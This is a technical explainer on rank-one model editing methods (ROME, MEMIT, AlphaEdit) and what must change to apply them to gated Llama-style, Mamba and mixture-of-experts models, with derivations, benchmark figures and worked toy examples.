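# Rank-one fact editing beyond GPT: Llama, Mamba and mixture-of-experts models

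## What does a rank-one fact edit do, and what did it assume about GPT?

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes a single fact in a trained language model by altering one of its weight matrices, without retraining. An edit to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, takes about two seconds on one graphics card. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, mainly to test a theory about where such models store facts. They tried it on GPT-2 XL and on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Most language models since then have a different internal design, and a method developed for GPT may not work on them.

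Fact editing treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "the Space Needle" (subject) "is in the city of" (relation) "Seattle" (object). An edit replaces the object, for example changing Seattle to Paris. After a good edit, the model places the Space Needle in Paris regardless of how the question is worded, and still places Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle.

### Inside a GPT layer

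A GPT model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL, 28 in GPT-J). Each layer makes two additions to each token's vector. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), adds what it computes from that token's vector alone. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream because the layers only add to it. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

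For one token at layer $l$ of GPT-2, leaving out constant bias terms:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}, \qquad m^{l} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(h^{l-1} + a^{l})\big)$$

The residual stream is $h$, the attention output is $a$ and the MLP output is $m$. The function $\gamma$ normalizes the vector, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The matrix $W_{fc}$ widens the vector from 1,600 numbers to 6,400, and the down-projection $W_{proj}$ brings it back to 1,600. ROME edits only the down-projection.

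In GPT-2, the MLP takes the residual stream as input after attention has added to it, which is why $a^{l}$ appears inside the brackets. GPT-J computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so its MLP takes only $\gamma(h^{l-1})$. The original work therefore already covered two layouts. In both, the MLP ends in a plain matrix whose output is added directly to the residual stream.

### Finding the place by causal tracing

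Meng and colleagues used a procedure they call causal tracing to find out which parts of the network matter for recalling a fact. They ran the same prompt through the model three times. In the first run, the model predicted "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown", and they stored every internal activation. In the second run, they added random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, which lowered the probability of "Seattle". In the third run, they added the same noise but restored the activation from the first run at a single token and layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered, that activation carried information that the prediction depended on. The increase in probability over the second run is the activation's indirect effect.

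Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one residual-stream vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, close to half of the loss. Restoring vectors near the top of the network at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the prediction is computed there. The new finding was the strong effect in the middle layers at the subject's last token.

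The experimenters then tested the MLPs and attention separately. Restoring a single MLP or attention output did almost nothing, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Next, they froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one higher up still did. Freezing attention did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

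Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs take an encoding of the subject and output what the model has memorized about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Traces of GPT-J looked broadly similar, with a bigger role for attention in the first few layers. These patterns are averages, and the paper includes counterexamples. The token that matters is "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows" in "Windows Media Player".

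### One edit, from prompt to weights

Any matrix $W$ turns an input vector $k$ into an output vector $Wk$, so we can treat $k$ as a key and $Wk$ as the value stored under it. (These are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" of attention.) ROME applies this view to the down-projection. The view requires only a linear map, so *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) could start from it even though Mamba has no MLPs.

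Suppose the edit is to move the Space Needle to Paris, in layer 18 of GPT-2 XL (counting from 0).

ROME first computes the key by running the model on text that ends in "Space Needle" and taking the vector that enters $W_{proj}$ at the subject's last token. That vector varies a little with the preceding text, so ROME has the model generate 20 short openings, puts each one in front of the name, and averages the 20 resulting keys. Without the openings, the combined score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

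ROME finds the value by gradient descent because no formula gives it. The model's weights stay fixed while the search adjusts a vector $z$, which replaces the MLP's output at that token, until the model gives "Paris" a high probability after the prompt. The search takes at most 20 steps. A second term in the loss penalizes any change in what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the Space Needle's city but the model still describes it as a tower. The final $z$ is $v_*$.

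What remains is to alter $W$ so that $k$ produces $v_*$ and other keys produce what they did before. For the second half ROME needs a picture of the other keys, and gets it from the key covariance $C$, the average of $kk^{T}$ over keys that it collects on Wikipedia text. Among all matrices that send $k$ to $v_*$, it picks the one that changes the outputs for those ordinary keys least, in total squared error:

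$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{T}}{k^{T}C^{-1}k}$$

The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name.

It is easy to check that this works. Multiply the new matrix by $k$. Because $C$ is symmetric, $(C^{-1}k)^{T}k$ equals $k^{T}C^{-1}k$ and cancels the denominator. What is left is $Wk + (v_* - Wk)$, which is $v_*$. For some other key $k'$, the output moves by

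$$(v_* - Wk)\;\frac{k^{T}C^{-1}k'}{k^{T}C^{-1}k}$$

So every input to the matrix receives the same shift, multiplied by a number that is 1 for the edited key and should be close to 0 for the rest. Without $C$, this number would depend on the plain overlap between two keys, and unrelated keys can overlap a good deal if they are all large in the same few directions. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which keys are often large in ordinary text, so that, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains, the edit does not activate on unrelated inputs. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) explains in statistical terms that, after rescaling by $C$, the keys of two independent concepts are uncorrelated and their product is about zero. That argument does not cover subjects that resemble the edited one. Another Seattle landmark may well have a similar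 key, so the edit should be expected to leak to such subjects first.

Computing the matrix $C$ also takes the most computing time. $C$ is invertible only if it is built from at least as many independent keys as a key has entries, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 in GPT-J. Common practice is to use far more. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimate that the usual amount is about 44 million tokens per edited layer, which takes 36 hours for GPT-J when several layers need it. They got nearly identical edits on GPT-J from about 32,000 tokens.

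### Measuring an edit

Two datasets recur throughout this literature. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper, has 21,919 records, each asking for a false fact. In one of them Percy Snow, an American football linebacker, becomes a goaltender. The record supplies the prompt for the edit, two paraphrases, and ten "neighborhood" prompts about other people who really are linebackers. From these come the three scores:

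- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object ("goaltender") is more probable than the true one ("linebacker") on the edit's own prompt.
- Generalization is the same share on the paraphrases.
- Specificity is the share of neighborhood prompts on which the true object is still the more probable of the two.

Papers often report the harmonic mean of the three as a single score.

The other dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with correct answers. Its efficacy and paraphrase scores are stricter than CounterFact's, since the new answer must be the model's top prediction. Its specificity score is a much weaker test because it checks a random unrelated fact, which even a crude edit is unlikely to change. On zsRE with GPT-2 XL, ROME reached 99.8% efficacy, and its specificity was 24.2%, the same as the unedited model's. Several worse editors scored almost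 the same on specificity, so CounterFact is the more informative test.

These are the published CounterFact results, in percent, for one edit at a time on a fresh copy of the model:

| Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL with ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J with ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

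The baseline for specificity is the unedited row, not 100. ROME lowered specificity by about three points on GPT-2 XL and four on GPT-J. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single MLP matrix also reached 100% efficacy on GPT-J, but its specificity dropped to 10.3% because the model gave the new answer for nearly everyone.

The scores can overstate an edit's success because they compare two probabilities and do not test what the model would write. When 15 volunteers compared generated texts, they were 1.8 times more likely to find ROME's consistent with the new fact than those of a constrained form of fine-tuning, but they found ROME's somewhat less fluent. An edit also works in only one direction, so changing what follows "The Space Needle is" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

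Repeated editing exposed a bug in ROME's released code. Certain single edits broke the model, leaving it to repeat one word over and over. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced this to the update formula, where the code used the averaged key in some places and the key of the bare prompt in others. The denominator $k^{T}C^{-1}k$ is always positive when the key is the same throughout, but with two different keys it can come close to zero, which makes the update enormous. Using the averaged key everywhere fixed the collapse. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the corrected code scored 97.9% on efficacy and 96.2% on generalization, against 62.4% and 59.1% for the original. Specificity was poor in both, at 59.5% for the corrected code and 52.1% for the original. The corrected code is the better starting point for porting ROME to a new model, and older figures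 for ROME under repeated editing may partly reflect the bug.

### Many facts at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME insists that the edited key produce its new value exactly. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, relaxes this to least squares: it minimizes the error on the new facts and the change to the old ones together. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$, and $R$ as the gap between the desired values and the current outputs, the update is

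$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the key covariance times a weight, 15,000 for GPT-J, that sets how strongly old facts count. For a single fact in a single layer this is ROME's update multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, with $s = k^{T}C_0^{-1}k$. It points the same way and stops a little or a lot short, depending on the weight. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that the two methods optimize one objective, and in their single edits to one layer of GPT-2 XL the scores differed by no more than 0.1 points. MEMIT's practical gain comes from handling a whole batch and spreading it over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. After 10,000 CounterFact edits it had 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% generalization and 73.7% specificity. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row with the code of the time, had about 50% on all three, which is what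 a coin toss would give.

AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), protects old facts with a projection instead of a penalty. It confines the update to the eigenvectors of the key covariance with eigenvalues below 0.01 (the "null space"). Ordinary keys barely extend in these directions, so the edit changes the matrix's output for them almost not at all. A further term protects earlier edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the main results in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, GPT-J kept 75.7% specificity, compared with the 63.6% that Fang and colleagues had measured for MEMIT. However, efficacy on GPT-J had dropped to 48.3% at 5,000 edits, then was back at 97.8% at 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether this recovery is an artifact of the evaluation.

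### Six assumptions

All three methods rely on six assumptions about the model. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J satisfy all six, but another architecture can violate any of them separately.

1. A linear matrix writes the fact into the residual stream. The algebra guarantees that the matrix puts out $v_*$. This helps only if the layer adds that output to the stream, without some further operation that distorts it on the way.
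2. The input to that matrix is one well-defined key. In GPT the key comes from one matrix and one nonlinear function. A gated MLP, as in Llama, multiplies two projections together to form it.
3. Recall runs through MLPs at the subject's last token. Tracing supports this on average, with exceptions like "Mitsubishi Electric", and Mamba has no MLPs for recall to run through.
4. Tracing shows which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 of GPT-2 XL because it lay at the centre of the MLPs' causal effect. When they tried edits at other layers and tokens, generalization peaked there too. That is encouraging, but it is a match in one model.
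5. Every token uses the same weights. In GPT any mention of the Space Needle passes through the edited matrix. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router decides token by token which of many small networks to use, and a mention could miss the edit altogether.
6. Keys from Wikipedia text represent what the edit must preserve. Wikipedia contains little mathematics or program code, so $C$ may leave the directions those skills depend on unguarded. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, made 20,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen3-8B and then gave it GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With Wikipedia keys it solved 10.9% of them. With keys from text that the model had generated itself, it solved 79.9%.

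## What is the key when the feed-forward block has a gate?

ROME needs one vector as the key for a fact, and the gated blocks in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models have several candidates.

The usual gated design is called SwiGLU. Its input $x$ is the token's residual-stream vector after normalization, and its output is

$$m = W_{down}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,x)\odot(W_{up}\,x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g)=\frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

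The sign $\odot$ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$ both widen the input to the same, larger number of entries, which we can call hidden units. For each unit, SiLU acts roughly like a valve. When its argument is strongly negative, the result is almost zero, so very little of what $W_{up}$ computed gets through. When the argument is large and positive, SiLU returns it nearly unchanged. The comparison is only rough because, as the argument falls below zero, SiLU dips to about −0.28 (at −1.28) before climbing back towards zero.

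Noam Shazeer proposed SwiGLU in 2020. *Prox* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted gated design and lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, which replaces SiLU with GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT. The argument below holds for both designs.

### Four candidates

| Vector | What separates it from the block's output |
|---|---|
| The input, $x$ | All three matrices and the gate |
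| The gate activation, $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}x)$ | Multiplication by the up-projection output, then $W_{down}$ |
| The up-projection output, $W_{up}x$ | Multiplication by the gate activation, then $W_{down}$ |
| The product of the two | $W_{down}$ only |

ROME's algebra treats a matrix as a store in which each key has one value. The product of the gate activation and the up-projection output meets this condition, because $W_{down}$ maps it linearly to the block's output. The up-projection output alone doesn't determine the block's output, since two tokens can share it but have different gate activations, and no fixed matrix could map one key to two different outputs. The gate activation alone fails for the same reason. The input $x$ does determine the output, but not linearly, so no single matrix maps one to the other and the formula can't be applied.

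The ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit updates apply unchanged if we take the product as $k$ and $W_{down}$ as $W$, because the key already includes the gate's effect.

Recent papers agree on this choice. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov et al., 2026) writes the key of an ordinary gated block as the product and poses the least-squares problem for the down-projection alone. *MuEdit* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) defines the key for the older two-matrix block, then adds that in a gated MLP the gated transformation produces the key and the output mapping is unchanged. *DOW-KE* (2026) gives the most general definition, in which the key is the input to the down-projection and the value is its output. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) likewise takes the entire intermediate activation as the key and edits only the output projection.

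Some formulas in this literature omit the gate. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured keys in Llama-2 and Llama-3 in *Knowledge in Superposition*, but wrote the block as $W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}x)$. *DOW-KE* gives the general definition, then simplifies to the same form. This notation is left over from GPT. It doesn't affect the algebra, which begins at the down-projection, but anyone who coded the formula literally for a Llama model would compute the wrong key.

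### The block as a memory

An older account of feed-forward blocks, due to Geva and colleagues in 2021, uses the words "key" and "value" for smaller things. It splits the output into the columns of the down-projection:

$$m = \sum_i k_i\,w_i, \qquad k_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{down}$, and $g_i$ and $u_i$ are unit $i$'s entries in $W_{gate}x$ and $W_{up}x$. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for gated models. Each column is a "value vector", and $k_i$ sets how much of it the block adds to the residual stream. ROME's key is the list of all the $k_i$, and ROME's value is the sum of the value vectors weighted by them.

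In GPT, one row of $W_{fc}$ determines when the block uses a column. A gated unit has two such rows, one in $W_{gate}$ and one in $W_{up}$, so *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) classifies units by how three weight vectors (gate, linear input and output) align. Some of its classes don't fit the simple description "pattern in, fact out". A depletion neuron, for example, removes from the residual stream the direction that its own gate row detects. The second row also lets a gated unit subtract its column, which happens when the gate is open and $u_i$ is negative. A GPT unit can add any amount of its column but can subtract only a little.

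It is less clear for gated models than for GPT-2 whether single columns mean anything on their own. Liu and colleagues studied four gated models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, looking for columns whose coefficient $k_i$ distinguishes true answers from false ones. They found a small set that did so far above chance, but when they projected the best of these columns onto the vocabulary, the nearest words had no visible connection with truth. Earlier work had matched about half of GPT-2's columns to a recognizable concept. Liu and colleagues mention gating as one possible reason for the difference, but did not test it. Truthfulness may also be too abstract to show up as a list of words. ROME does not need single columns to be meaningful, because it does not look for one column that stores a fact. Its update adds a multiple of the same vector to every column, in proportions given by $C^{-1}k$.

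### A small edit, done three ways

Take a block with three hidden units and an output of two numbers. At the subject's last token, $W_{gate}x$ is $(2, 0, -1)$ and $W_{up}x$ is $(1, 3, 2)$. SiLU turns the first vector into $(1.76, 0, -0.27)$. Multiplying entry by entry gives the key:

$$k = (1.76,\; 0,\; -0.54)$$

Let the down-projection be

$$W_{down} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

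The block's present output is then $(1.76, -0.54)$. Suppose the value search has returned a target of $(0, 2)$. The gap between target and output is $(-1.76, 2.54)$. With the key covariance $C$ set to the identity matrix for simplicity, the denominator in ROME's formula is $k^{T}k = 3.39$, and the update is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{3.39}\begin{pmatrix}-1.76\\2.54\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.76&0&-0.54\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.915&0&0.279\\1.318&0&-0.402\end{pmatrix}$$

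The edited matrix is

$$\hat W_{down}=\begin{pmatrix}0.085&0&0.279\\1.318&1&0.598\end{pmatrix}$$

We can check the edited matrix by multiplying it by the key. Up to rounding, the first row gives $0.085\times1.76-0.279\times0.54=0$ and the second gives $1.318\times1.76-0.598\times0.54=2$. The middle column is unchanged because the second unit contributes nothing to this key.

We can also try to reach $(0, 2)$ by changing $W_{up}$ and keeping $W_{down}$ fixed. The gate activations stay at $(1.76, 0, -0.27)$. To bring the first output down to 0, the first unit's up value only has to go from 1 to 0. The second output depends on the second and third units, but the second unit's gate activation is exactly zero, so changing its up value has no effect. The third unit's gate is nearly closed, so its up value has to change a lot, from 2 to about −7.4, to satisfy $-0.27\,u_3=2$.

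Writing these new up values into $W_{up}$ is also a rank-one edit, with $x$ as the key and the second-moment matrix of block inputs in place of $C$. It keeps the up-projection outputs of other tokens roughly constant, but it should protect their block outputs, which also depend on their own gates. Suppose another token's input overlaps with the edited one by a tenth, as measured by ROME's overlap coefficient, and its third gate has a large value, 1.76. Its third up value shifts by a tenth of −9.4, its gate multiplies that by 1.76, and its second output drops by 1.66. The edited token's second output rose by 2.54, so the side effect is about two thirds as large as the edit and in the opposite direction. In the $W_{down}$ edit, a token whose key overlaps by a tenth receives a tenth of the shift.

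These toy numbers exaggerate the difficulty, because a real block has thousands of units and a sensible method would mostly change those whose gates are open. One could also measure damage at the block's output, which is linear in $W_{up}$ for any fixed token. But the damage would then depend on each token's gate activations, so the sum over ordinary text would no longer reduce to one matrix $C$ that a program can compute once and invert. The program would instead have to solve for all the entries of $W_{up}$ at once, tens of millions of them in a Llama-size model.

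Editing $W_{gate}$ adds one more step, since SiLU is applied between the matrix and the product. One would have to choose the product, divide it by the up-projection outputs to get the required gate activations, and then find the arguments at which SiLU takes those values. This works well in the toy case. The second unit, which was useless before, has an up value of 3, and moving the gate arguments from $(2, 0, -1)$ to about $(0, 1.12, -1)$ gives the target. But SiLU never goes below −0.28, so some targets have no solution. For example, no change to $W_{gate}$ could reach a target of $(-1, 2)$, because only the first unit feeds the first output and its up value is 1. For gate activations between −0.28 and 0, the solution is not unique, because two arguments give the same value.

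### Averaging over contexts

ROME averages the key over random openings, which needs some care in a gated block. Averaging the gate activation and the up-projection output separately, then multiplying the averages, would give a different vector from averaging their products.

Averaging the key over contexts gives a different result from averaging the gate activations and up values separately and then multiplying them. Suppose there are two units and two contexts. In the first context, the gate activations are $(2, 0)$ and the up values are $(1, 3)$, so the key is $(2, 0)$. In the second, they are $(0, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$, so the key is $(0, 2)$. The average key is $(1, 1)$, but the average gate activations $(1, 1)$ and average up values $(2, 2)$ multiply to $(2, 2)$. For each unit, the average key minus the product of the averages is the covariance between its gate activation and its up value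 across contexts.

With $C$ as the identity, an edit built on $(1, 1)$ shifts the output by the full intended amount in both contexts, while one built on $(2, 2)$ shifts it by half. More generally, if the formula uses the true average key throughout, the shifts over the contexts that went into the average always average out to the intended one. Only the average of the products has this property, so the safe implementation records the inputs of $W_{down}$ directly and averages them. Mixing two versions of the key in one formula caused the collapses that Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli found in ROME's original code.

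An average is a good key only if the keys it summarizes are fairly close together. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured this on Llama-2 with 100 CounterFact examples. They compared keys after rescaling by $C$ and set the similarity of the original key to itself at 1. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text lowered the similarity to between 0.2 and 0.9. Rephrasing the subject ("Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia") or shuffling its tokens generally lowered it to below 0.4. If two keys are about equally long, a similarity of 0.2 means the second receives about a fifth of the intended shift, which may well be too little to change the answer.

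Liu and colleagues saw a related effect in single units. In a unit that separates true from false answers well, the true answer to a given question consistently has a higher coefficient than the false one (or consistently a lower one, depending on the unit). But the coefficients shift so much between questions that true and false answers overlap heavily overall, so no fixed threshold would separate them. Neither group of researchers ran the same test on a GPT model, so it is unknown how much of this instability comes from the gate. In GPT, too, attention adds context to the vector that the first MLP matrix receives.

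Yan and colleagues went further, concluding that the model's own activations make poor keys. They trained a small adapter that brings the keys for different phrasings of a subject closer together and activates only for edited subjects. On their perturbed prompts, adding the adapter to an editor raised the success rate by up to 66.4 percentage points. Unlike a plain rank-one edit, this method adds a component to the model.

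### Keys of either sign

GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2, multiplies its argument by the probability that a standard normal variable lies below that argument (*Ghost in the Kernel*, 2026). It follows that GELU's minimum is about −0.17, so every entry of a GPT-2 key is either positive or very slightly negative. The entries of a gated key have no such lower bound, because each is the product of a gate activation, which can be large, and an up-projection output, which can be large and negative.

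Large gate activations seem to matter. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), suppressing the part of the SiLU curve that grows without limit made trained SwiGLU models worse. The models were tiny (9 and 30 million parameters), and models trained from the start with a gate that falls off again at large inputs did about as well. For large positive inputs, SiLU is close to a straight line, so a unit's entry in the key is roughly the product of two linear functions of $x$. Such products are likely to be more extreme than single GELU outputs, with a few very large entries and many small ones.

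No direct measurement of how this affects editing appears to exist, so the following is inference. If two keys have almost no negative entries, their plain overlap can hardly be negative, and units that are active for most tokens raise it for every pair. In gated keys, a unit that is active for two tokens can raise or lower the overlap, depending on the signs of the two up values, so many contributions should cancel. Unrelated gated keys should therefore overlap less to begin with. When they do overlap, the overlap can be negative, in which case an edit pushes the other subject away from the new answer.

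The correction by $C^{-1}$ probably removes much of this difference, because it downweights the positive component that GPT keys share. Gating should therefore change the plain overlap more than the corrected overlap, which is the only one ROME uses.

The closest measurements come from Hu and colleagues, who computed the corrected overlap between pairs of facts, the coefficient that determines how far an edit leaks to another key. They did this in GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, which have no gate, and in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, which do. In every model, the distribution was centred on a sharp peak at zero and had heavy tails, meaning that a few pairs overlapped far more than the rest. Larger models had more nearly orthogonal keys. The similarity in shape fits the idea that correction evens out the effect of the gate, but the models also differ in size, training data and vocabulary, and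 Hu and colleagues did not set out to isolate gating.

Edits go wrong in the heavy tails, which Llama-2 also has. Yan and colleagues found that the keys for two basketball players, Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, overlap noticeably after correction, so an edit to one is likely to affect the other. These effects also add up over many edits. In Hu and colleagues' formula for a series of edits, the total disturbance of a fact is the sum of every later edit's shift times its overlap with that fact's key, so the earliest edits are disturbed most.

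### Experiments on the gate and up matrices

$W_{down}$ is algebraically convenient to edit, but that does not prove it is the best place for a new fact. Several groups have edited the other matrices with methods that do not need a linear store.

In *Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-forward Layers*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the first and second MLP matrices as targets for ordinary gradient descent. They edited facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have no gate. For single CounterFact edits on GPT-J, both choices reached 100% efficacy and about 98% generalization, but specificity was 28.9% when they trained the first matrix and 6.0% when they trained the second. On GPT-2 XL, training the first matrix gave better generalization (83.8% against 71.0%) and slightly worse specificity (66.2% against 68.3%). These results are weak evidence against ROME,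 which also edits the second matrix but kept 78.9% specificity on GPT-J. Most of the loss of specificity must therefore come from the unconstrained training, not the choice of matrix.

Qiu and colleagues did test a gated model, Llama-2-7B, though not on fact edits. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a low-rank matrix and adds it to a frozen one, to teach the model six tasks such as question answering and news classification. These are the average accuracies, in percent, for each matrix trained alone:

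| Matrix trained | LoRA of rank 8 | LoRA of rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| $W_{gate}$ | 68.1 | 67.0 |
| $W_{up}$ | 68.3 | 68.2 |
| $W_{down}$ | 63.0 | 59.8 |

$W_{down}$ came last both times. However, the averages are noisy because two of the six tasks have test sets of 100 questions or fewer, and $W_{down}$ was well ahead of the other two on news classification at rank 8. Learning a task from thousands of examples is also very different from changing one fact.

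*POME* (2025) makes a similar comparison. It takes a Llama-2-7B already fine-tuned on mathematics and reshapes the fine-tuning change in one type of matrix at a time. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 68.9% for $W_{gate}$, 69.7% for $W_{up}$ and 68.2% for $W_{down}$. On a harder test, the three accuracies were within 0.1 points of one another.

The clearest evidence that the gate and up matrices can carry actual fact edits comes from *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Its method also solves a least-squares problem, but it gets its targets from gradients. For each matrix, it records the input vector at the position of the answer, rather than the subject, and the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output. It then looks for the weight change that moves the outputs a small step against those gradients. The method doesn't have to invert SiLU, because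 the gradient already accounts for it. For $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$, the key in this method is $x$, the input to the block.

In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues edited $W_{gate}$ in some layers and $W_{up}$ in others. After 20,000 zsRE edits, the model gave the new answer to 90.1% of the edited questions and 87.4% of the paraphrases. Specificity was 49.5%, up from 38.9% in the unedited model. In Mistral-7B they edited $W_{down}$ instead, and the corresponding figures were 85.3%, 80.8% and 47.4%. The gap can't be attributed to the choice of matrix, because the models also differ. Gu and colleagues took each model's choice of matrix from an earlier editor, RLEdit, and did not vary it.

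UltraEdit also omits the key covariance. It scales each entry of the recorded vectors and gradients by running averages, and Gu and colleagues argue that this makes the covariance close enough to the identity to drop from the formula. The argument is mathematically doubtful, because rescaling entries one by one doesn't remove the correlations between them. But the scaling clearly matters in practice, since removing it lowered efficacy, averaged over three models, from 84.5% to 36.2%.

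Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) come closest to a fair comparison in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 zsRE facts, training one location at a time. In every layer they tried the up-projection, the down-projection, the full MLP, the attention part and the whole layer, which took 160 runs for Llama alone. Nearly every location could learn the facts almost perfectly, and the down-projection was the most consistent from layer to layer. Training the full MLP or the whole layer generalized better to paraphrases, while training only the up- or down-projection did less harm to the model's general abilities. They finally chose a down-projection for Llama and Qwen and an entire layer for Mistral.

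Yang and colleagues used gradient descent over many passes through the data, and they did not train $W_{gate}$ by itself. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares the same single-fact edits in each of the three matrices of one gated model, with the layer and the size of the change held equal. For now, the case for $W_{down}$ rests on its exact formula and its steadiness in Yang and colleagues' runs.

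## What else has to change to run the edit on a Llama-style model?

ROME runs on a Llama model once the program takes its key from the input of the down-projection. Most of the remaining differences from GPT-2 and GPT-J change only the numbers in an edit, and some have no effect. The exception is a normalization step after the MLP, which Gemma and OLMo 2 have but Llama lacks. This step changes the edited matrix's output before it reaches the residual stream, so the stream can receive the wrong value even when the matrix's output is exactly right.

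### Biases, input normalization and block order

GPT-2 adds a constant vector, called a bias, to the output of the down-projection, but Llama's MLP has no biases. The edit doesn't need to change for this, because it depends only on the difference between the desired and current outputs. A bias would be part of both and cancel out.

GPT-2 normalizes the input of each block with a function called LayerNorm. Most newer models use a simpler one, RMSNorm, for which *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives the formula

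$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \rho\odot\frac{\sqrt{d}\,x}{|x|}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in $x$, $|x|$ is its length and $\rho$ is a list of learned gains, one per entry. Programs also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. In Llama this step comes before the MLP, so it affects a subject's key but not what the edit does with that key. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the entries. An edit that raised every entry of the stream equally would therefore have no effect on later layers in GPT-2, but it would affect them in Llama.

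LayerNorm and RMSNorm both discard the length of the residual stream vector, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls "layernorm blindness". An edit can therefore influence later layers only by changing the vector's direction, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. ROME accounts for this automatically because it runs the model's actual later layers when searching for the value.

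The order of attention and MLP requires no changes either. Llama, Mistral and Qwen run them one after the other, as GPT-2 does, and ROME supported GPT-J, which runs them in parallel, from the start.

### When a normalization follows the MLP

Google DeepMind's report on its second family of open models, *Gemma 2* (2024), describes RMSNorm on both the input and the output of every attention and feed-forward block. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) keeps both, and Gemma 4 does too, according to Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes only the outputs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) writes its feed-forward step as

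$$h_{out} = h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{MLP}(h))$$

The OLMo team made the change to keep training stable. The change and an extra normalization inside attention together lowered their measure of sudden gradient jumps from 0.108 to 0.069.

Let $m$ be the output of the down-projection and $c$ the contribution that reaches the stream:

$$c = \rho\odot\frac{\sqrt d\,m}{|m|}$$

If an edit doubles $m$, it also doubles $|m|$, so $c$ stays the same. If all the gains equal $r$, the contribution $c$ always has length $r\sqrt d$, and an edit can change only its direction. With unequal gains, the possible values of $c$ lie on an ellipsoid, so an edit can lengthen $c$ somewhat by turning $m$ towards entries with large gains, but never beyond $\sqrt d$ times the largest gain.

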